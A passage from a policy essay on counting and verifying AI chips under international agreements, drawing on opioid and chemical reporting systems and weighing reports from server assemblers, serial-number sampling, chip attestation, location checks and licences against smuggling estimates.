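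However, pharmacies and doctors do not report to ARCOS what they dispense. The database identifies them as buyers because they hold DEA registrations, but much of the diversion happened after the drugs reached pharmacies, when doctors wrote prescriptions without medical need and pharmacies filled them.

### What the opioid records later showed

The public saw little of this detail until 2019, when a court released records to The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper publisher in a lawsuit by local governments against drug companies. The Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped from 2006 through 2012, with annual shipments growing from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. The average was 36 pills per person per year nationwide and 203 in Mingo County, West Virginia.

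In 2018, a US House committee reported that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over roughly a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, a Mingo County town of about 3,000 people. Some customers came from outside the town, and doctors prescribed many of the pills for real pain, so the shipment records do not show how many were diverted. An analyst could still use them to decide where to investigate.

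The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and had not effectively used its data systems or its strongest enforcement powers. In January 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DEA did only limited proactive analysis of the industry's reports. Investigators mostly used ARCOS once they already had a suspect. The GAO recommended that the DEA make more use of algorithms to find suspicious patterns.

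Distributors could not easily do the analysis themselves. Each knew its own sales to a pharmacy but not its competitors', so a pharmacy could buy a plausible quantity from each of several suppliers. Only the DEA could add the sales together. In 2018 Congress required the DEA to tell distributors how many other suppliers a pharmacy had and how much those suppliers sold it.

On the whole, complete reporting recorded the flood of opioids but did little to prevent it. It probably did discourage some thefts between distributor and pharmacy, because the missing drugs would have shown up as a shortfall in someone's records. The DEA also used its records in cases against distributors. McKesson, one of the largest, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. That evidently did not deter it, and in 2017 it paid $150 million over similar failures.

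The records had more effect in the lawsuits. In 2022, McKesson and two other large distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to fund a clearinghouse that combines their sales data and looks for suspicious buyers, which is roughly the analysis the DEA could already have been doing.

### How definitions would affect AI servers

Reports without common definitions would also produce false alarms about AI servers. Suppose an assembler in Mexico sells 100 eight-GPU servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a data centre in Malaysia and has them shipped there directly. Mexico records Singapore as the destination because it uses the country on the invoice. Singapore and Malaysia record only what physically arrives, so Singapore has no record of the servers.

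| Route | Declared exports from Mexico | Declared imports at the other end | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico to Singapore | 800 GPUs | 0 | 800 missing |
| Mexico to Malaysia | 0 | 800 GPUs | 800 unexplained |

Nothing has been diverted, but each of the two false alarms is larger than the 592 GPUs that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case. If governments exchanged only national totals, a few dozen such deals could hide a real diversion. Serial numbers would largely solve this, because the 800 on Mexico's list would also appear on Malaysia's, and a computer could match them in seconds.

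The lesson from the chemical system therefore applies fully to totals but much less to lists. An agreement would still need a few binding definitions, such as when a GPU becomes reportable and whether a chip sent for repair has been exported. It should not let each country decide which traders are too small to report, since this would repeat the benzilic acid problem and let smugglers avoid reporting by keeping their orders small.

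Persuading governments to share the lists is harder, because the lists would reveal where their largest companies are building data centres. Countries that resist sharing data on individual chemical sales would probably resist sharing them too.

### Who would add up the sales

The reports would give an agency a manageable amount of data to analyse. The first part of ARCOS that the Post obtained contained about 380 million transactions over seven years, or 54 million a year. In April 2026, manufacturers were building Nvidia racks at a rate that would use about 7.2 million GPUs a year. If each GPU changed hands four times and every transfer had its own entry, there would be 29 million entries a year. Most entries would cover a whole rack or shipment, so the actual number would be much smaller.

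The most useful analysis would simply add up what each buyer received from all its suppliers and compare the total with the electricity available at its declared sites. This check could have flagged Flying Tiger, whose rented server room lacked the power for its order, and might have raised questions about Company-1, Supermicro's customer in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed would have been a harder case. It had agreements for nearly 200 megawatts of capacity, so its purchases could have looked reasonable, as did those of a busy pharmacy with a prescription for every pill. Analysis can help choose which warehouse to visit, but an inspector still has to go there, and someone must have the power to stop further deliveries until the question is resolved.

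The threat of a later penalty would also deter chip traders less than it eventually deterred drug distributors. McKesson has assets and can expect to stay in business, so it can pay penalties for conduct found in its records a decade later. A small trader that makes about $36,000 on each diverted GPU can close before anyone reads its reports. Someone has to analyze such a trader's reports within weeks, before the next delivery.

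### Easier to identify, harder to write off

Chips are in some ways easier to track than chemicals and pills. One litre of solvent can't be told apart from another, and American law requires serial numbers on packages of prescription drugs but not on the pills inside. Every accelerator has its own serial number and is expensive enough to justify checking. If an inspection cost $1,000 per server, it would add about 0.3% to the price of a $300,000 server.

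There are also fewer places to start counting AI chips than chemicals. The OPCW lists 5,502 declarable chemical facilities in 80 countries, while Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron together built about 86% of Nvidia's racks in April 2026.

Nobody can legally buy opioids for resale without a DEA registration, so a seller reporting to ARCOS always has a number to enter for the buyer, whether the buyer is a trader or the last holder in the chain, such as a pharmacy. AI chips currently have no equivalent requirement. An agreement on chips could create one by allowing only registered holders to receive large quantities of accelerators. Whether a firm like Flying Tiger called itself a trader or a final user would then matter less, provided that all registered holders had to report, including those in the position of a pharmacy.

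The main disadvantage is that chips are not used up. A chemical can leave the accounts once a factory has turned it into plastic, as can a pill once a patient has swallowed it. A GPU can run for years and then go to another owner, perhaps a small company that has never filed a report. At the April 2026 rate and with a working life of five years, the accounts would have to cover about 36 million GPUs in Nvidia racks alone, and regulators could lose track of some at every resale.

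That durability gives inspectors longer to find a missing chip, since they can still read its serial number years later. But an old loss also stays dangerous, because a chip falsely recorded as scrapped in 2026 could still work in 2030. A GPU could therefore be removed from the accounts only after someone had watched its destruction.

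## Chip-counting agreements with and without the assemblers

Published proposals for AI agreements cover in detail the factories that make chips and the data centres that run them, but most barely mention the server manufacturers in between.

### Which proposals include assembly

Scher and Thiergart recommend three kinds of record. Chip owners would register their chips and where they keep them, and update the register at every sale. Firms in "key parts" of the supply chain would register their production sites. Firms would also keep a chain of custody, documenting each transfer and period of storage.

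They never name server assemblers, saying only that chips "undergo further development" between the chip factory and the data centre. An assembler might still qualify as a key part, but they suggest choosing those parts by looking for bottlenecks. Because dozens of plants can build servers, this method would probably leave assembly out.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text, a full draft that covers server assembly. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on AI that far surpasses people. Under the draft, an international body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until it is in a declared data centre. The article on production lists "testing, packaging, and assembly" among the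 monitored activities, and the notes make clear that "assembly" means server assembly. The draft leaves the exact list to an annex, so negotiators could still drop server assembly.

Several other clauses would affect assemblers. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would rule out false scrap entries. A plant would have to stop making chips if inspectors could not track them there. The registers cover any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a literal reading would require three eight-GPU servers on a pallet to be in a declared facility.

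Firms would also have to give 14 days' notice of each transfer and wait for approval. A GPU can easily move four times, from packaging plant to board maker, tray maker, rack builder and data centre. If every firm waited for the goods to arrive before giving notice, the rule would add eight weeks to the journey, though firms with steady orders could presumably give notice earlier.

Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by collecting several years of sales records from chip companies, distributors and server makers. Their examples of server makers are all brands (Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo), and the list omits the assemblers Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. The draft also suggests that a chip agreement could get inspectors into Taiwanese plants by copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors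 under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry. That wording covers distributors, and probably assemblers that buy chips and resell them inside servers. But Belfield also describes a minimum version that leaves out both assemblers and distributors, with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

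Other proposals would cover assemblers only by implication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry in which firms must report whenever they possess, transfer or decommission a chip, and assemblers do at least the first two. An earlier treaty sketch, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), would allow the most powerful chips only in production sites, data centres, storage, elimination sites or time-limited transit between them. A server plant would have to count as one of these sites, presumably a production site, to hold these chips legally.

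Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, including the two by Scher. Six would track chip production and seven would keep a registry of chip locations. The comparison has no category for server assembly or distribution. The system Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracks each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, with no step between packaging and installation.

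They expect this to be technically sufficient. They reason that inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement starts, because no one could hide new chips later. But they concede that someone could take chips during transport. If enough chips can disappear between packaging and installation, inspectors would have to keep searching.

### What reports from the two ends cannot show

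Suppose that only packaging plants and data centres report. This "ends-only" design resembles Belfield's six-company registry. It is cheap, and it covers the two places where chips are easiest to count. Inspectors would know how many chips had left packaging and how many had reached a data centre:

chips packaged − chips installed = pipeline stock + recorded losses + diverted chips

They would know the left-hand side exactly if both ends reported honestly. On the right, they would have to estimate pipeline stock, because nobody who held it would report:

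pipeline stock = weekly output × weeks in the pipeline

An output of 6 million GPUs a year, an illustrative figure somewhat below the April 2026 rate for Nvidia racks alone, comes to about 115,000 a week. If inspectors believe that a GPU spends eight to ten weeks between packaging and installation, they would expect the pipeline to hold between 920,000 and 1.15 million GPUs when none have been diverted. The two weeks of uncertainty amount to about 230,000 GPUs, and someone could divert that many while the remaining figures still looked normal.

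Two weeks is a tight allowance, because a batch of racks can fail its tests, a shipment can go by sea instead of by air, or a building's power connection can take months.

### Compared with the smuggling trade

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is the best available comparison for the 230,000 figure. It covers 2024 and 2025, and its ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
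|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The central figures for the two years do not quite add up to the total because they are medians of lopsided distributions.

Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. For the one based on diversion, it added up alleged cases from indictments and journalism, which involve about 157,000 chips. It lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for unnoticed smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of the smuggling has come to light, with a range of a tenth to four fifths. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

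On the resale side, they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then scaled up the result because some buyers import chips without a middleman.

The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the diversion side and about 700,000 from the resale side. This agreement is reassuring, but the two sides share some cases, so they are not fully independent, and each has a wide range. Two cases, Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 alleged chips. The estimate allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, which is sensible because many of them may have been in storage. The estimate is good enough to show the scale of smuggling but not to check anyone's accounts.

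Even so, the ends-only design compares poorly. The 230,000 GPUs that could be concealed in two weeks of pipeline equal about half the central estimate of chips smuggled over two years, and about 80% of those smuggled in 2025. The share is larger when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's figures count a B200, one of the Blackwell GPUs, as about 2.5 H100s, so 230,000 B200s would equal about 580,000 H100s, not far below the central estimate for both years.

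The comparison must account for the 230,000 being a one-time allowance, while smuggling continues week after week. A diverted chip never reaches a declared data centre, so it permanently adds to the difference between packaged and installed chips. If smugglers kept taking chips at the 2025 rate of about 5,400 a week, they would use up the allowance in about ten months. After that, chips would appear to spend longer in the pipeline than legitimate shipments should. Ends-only reports would therefore eventually expose steady smuggling if output stayed level. If output rose by half, the same two weeks would cover 346,000 GPUs, and smugglers would have several more months before they used up the allowance.

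Serial numbers would help a good deal. If the packaging plant listed every GPU with its date, inspectors could investigate any that had not appeared in a data centre after, say, six months. But some chips take that long for legitimate reasons, because they are spares or are waiting for electricity. If these are 2% of output, they would add 120,000 chips a year to the overdue list. A theft of 5,000 would be about 4% of the list, and inspectors would have no record from after packaging to show which firm to ask.

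### Adding assemblers and distributors

How much the other firms' reports would help depends on how the two weeks of uncertainty are divided among the places where chips wait. In the invented division below, the time chips spend with assemblers is uncertain by a week and a half, 5% of chips pass through distributors, where their stay is uncertain by four weeks, and shipments often run about two days late.

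| GPUs that could be missing unnoticed | Packagers and data centres | Plus assemblers | Plus distributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At assemblers | 173,000 | 0 | 0 |
| At distributors | 23,000 | 23,000 | 0 |
| In transit | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | 58,000 | 35,000 |

On these assumptions, honest reports from assemblers remove three quarters of the uncertainty. Distributors' reports remove only another tenth, but chips may be more likely to go missing at distributors than elsewhere.

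The 35,000 chips in transit are less of a problem than they seem, because when both the sender and the receiver report, each shipment has a number, a list of contents and an expected date. Crates often arrive two days late, but a delay of three weeks would be reason to inquire. A thief could therefore hide a crate for a few days, but not for the ten months that an ends-only design might allow.

Adding distributors would be harder than the table suggests. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but explain that these mostly sell to resellers, which are numerous and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paperwork through that network, and they rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because firms can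 forge documents.

Critics object to having auditors reconstruct a chip's history afterwards, with no right to see foreign companies' records. A duty to report each transfer as it happens would be easier to run, since a reseller would only have to forward the serial numbers it received from the firm before it. Forgery would remain a problem, particularly among resellers that open and close quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a blunter solution: limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power instead, so that fewer chips would need a reseller.

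### A false report of "still in stock"

The zeros in the table depend on honest reports. Suppose an assembler with 50,000 GPUs on its books has secretly sold 500 of them but still lists them as stock. Because the manager calculated the closing stock instead of counting it, the totals balance and the assembler's figures match those of neighbouring firms.

An unchecked report could be worse than no report. Here, those 500 GPUs would appear as counted stock, so inspectors might look elsewhere. In an ends-only design, the GPUs would at least be part of a gap that inspectors knew about.

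A false inventory record can go undetected until someone counts the chips. If inspectors come every three months on a known date, a manager who sells 500 chips the day after a visit has three months to move them and prepare an explanation. Serial numbers can shorten that time, because the same 500 numbers will stay on the inventory list while the rest of the stock turns over. If a plant normally ships a GPU within five weeks, one listed for twenty weeks needs explaining. The manager could call it a spare or a repair, which is another reason to begin a count in the repair area.

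A count does not have to include all 50,000 chips. If 500 are missing, a random sample of 299 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 50 are missing, the sample has to be about ten times as large for the same chance.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a check for chips already in data centres that would also suit assembly plants. A regulator would pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which is too short a time to bring most chips back from another country. At an assembly plant, inspectors could announce 299 serial numbers in the morning and ask to see those GPUs switched on by the next day. Some would be inside finished racks, which the plant could switch on at its test stations.

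### Where the trail stops

Without assemblers' reports, inspectors might establish that 5,000 GPUs were missing without knowing whom to question. Suppose the GPUs left a packaging plant in Taiwan, and three assemblers, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, received similar goods that month. Each government could truthfully say that it had no evidence of a loss on its territory. In an agreement between rivals, an untraceable gap could do more harm than a traced one, because each side could suspect the other.

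Belfield proposes that the last holder in the chain of custody be responsible for a diverted chip, which gives every firm a reason to watch its customers. In his six-company registry, however, Foxconn could be held responsible for chips it had already sold. Nvidia would report selling a GPU to Foxconn, but if Foxconn put it into a rack for a small cloud company outside the six, the registry would have no later entry. Foxconn would remain the last recorded holder of that GPU and of every other one it had sold outside the group, so it would probably ask to join the registry to show that it no longer held them.

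Without the assemblers, inspectors would also lose the record of which GPUs went into which rack. This hardly matters at a declared data centre, because software can read the GPUs' identifying numbers once the rack is running. It matters for a rack in a crate, whose outside label would be meaningless without the assembler's list, and even more for a rack that turns up somewhere it should not be. Gigabyte says it used the serial number of the GB300 rack in Shanghai to trace it to a Malaysian customer. Without the assembler's records, inspectors would have needed access to the GPUs themselves, in a building whose owner had a strong reason to refuse them entry.

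### Chips that identify themselves

There is still a good case for leaving the assemblers out. It rests on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a key built in at manufacture.

Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the list. A replica with a copied serial number cannot produce the signature.

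The packaging plant could publish its list of keys, each chip could reply when a data centre switched it on, and software would match the replies to the list. Assemblers could not affect the match, so an agreement would not require trusting Aivres or Supermicro. It would also need no inspectors in dozens of factories, and the assemblers would not have to reveal how many racks each customer was buying.

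The same reply can give a rough location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server that sent the question. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip in China rather than Europe at "a few microseconds", but over 8,000 kilometres of fibre it would be about 80 milliseconds, which is far easier to measure. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers, or at most about the price of four racks a year. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version for Blackwell. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

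A missing chip would be much less of a threat if chips also needed a current licence to run. Belfield discusses signed licences that expire and must be renewed regularly, as do Scher and Thiergart. If a new GPU got its first licence only after it had replied from a declared data centre, a thief who took it from an assembler could not use it. The 230,000 GPUs in the pipeline would then pose little danger, and their exact number would matter mainly for insurance.

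### What this would need

Such a system works only if nobody can extract a chip's private key. A government that got the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip at a declared data centre while running the real chip elsewhere. H100s already have keys, but Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They expect new chips with better protection to take at least two years, partly because rival governments would need to be confident that the chips had no back door. Scher and colleagues estimate that robust mechanisms would take two to five years. Weaker ones might be ready in months and would probably stop ordinary smugglers.

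The check also has to be compulsory. Nvidia describes its software as opt-in, and *The Closing Window* points out that a mechanism its owner can switch off cannot rule out that a chip is in use at an unauthorised site. The verifying servers need protection, since anyone who controls one can fake the timings. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private line could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Ordinary internet traffic takes longer than light needs to cover the same distance in fibre, so a system that tolerates ordinary delays leaves some room for this.

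Every chip designer would have to take part, including Google, Amazon and Chinese firms such as Huawei, and older chips would remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Most of those chips could not be matched against a factory list of keys unless someone first found them and updated or modified them.

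Scher and Thiergart suggest a quicker option than waiting for new chips, which is to put an existing GPU or a whole server in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor that reports on it. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and mass production and fitting another year. The case could be added after the chip leaves the factory and before it reaches the data centre. For new servers, the obvious place to do this is the assembly plant, so an agreement meant to avoid relying on assemblers would depend on them to install its main safeguard.

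### Chips that do not answer

Even perfect keys would identify only the chips that reply. A GPU in a crate cannot reply because it has no power or network connection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that location checks start only after installation and would not reveal a diversion in transit. A powered GPU in an undeclared data centre also cannot reply if its owner disconnects it from the internet, so the verifier cannot distinguish it from one in a crate.

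At any time, the silent chips would include the whole pipeline, around a million GPUs in the example above, as well as chips that had failed. Staff at one American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of their A100s and H100s each year. At that rate, some 91,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would fail and go silent every year. A secret data centre with 10,000 GPUs would add about 1% to the silent total. To notice it, inspectors would need to know how many chips ought to be silent, which would require a count of pipeline stock.

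*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the chance of catching a careful violator is only as high as it is at the weakest point, since the violator can choose where to cheat. A government that wanted undeclared chips would therefore take them before they started responding to daily checks in a data centre.

Inspectors also could not count on finding the site by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Someone who diverted 230,000 Blackwell GPUs could spread them over nearly sixty sites of about that size. Splitting a large training run among many sites wastes some computing power, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that newer methods can combine different types of chip, so an operator could add older, unregistered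 hardware to make up the loss.

Working licences would solve the problem, because a chip that failed to check in would soon stop running. Scher and Thiergart think a software update might let current chips run a basic licence system, but that a state could very likely defeat it. Until most chips have secure licences, an agreement needs a count of the chips between the factory and the data centre, and assemblers hold most of those.

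Attestation could make the assemblers' reports more believable in the meantime. Every GPU is already powered on at the test station, so if the plant connected the station to an outside verifier, each GPU could sign a random number during its test, and the verifier would record the date, plant and rack. The assembler could not forge the signatures without breaking the keys. It could still sell a rack the day after the test, so inspectors would have to keep counting the stock. But if a GPU went missing, they would have a record that it was working weeks after it left packaging, and in which plant and rack.
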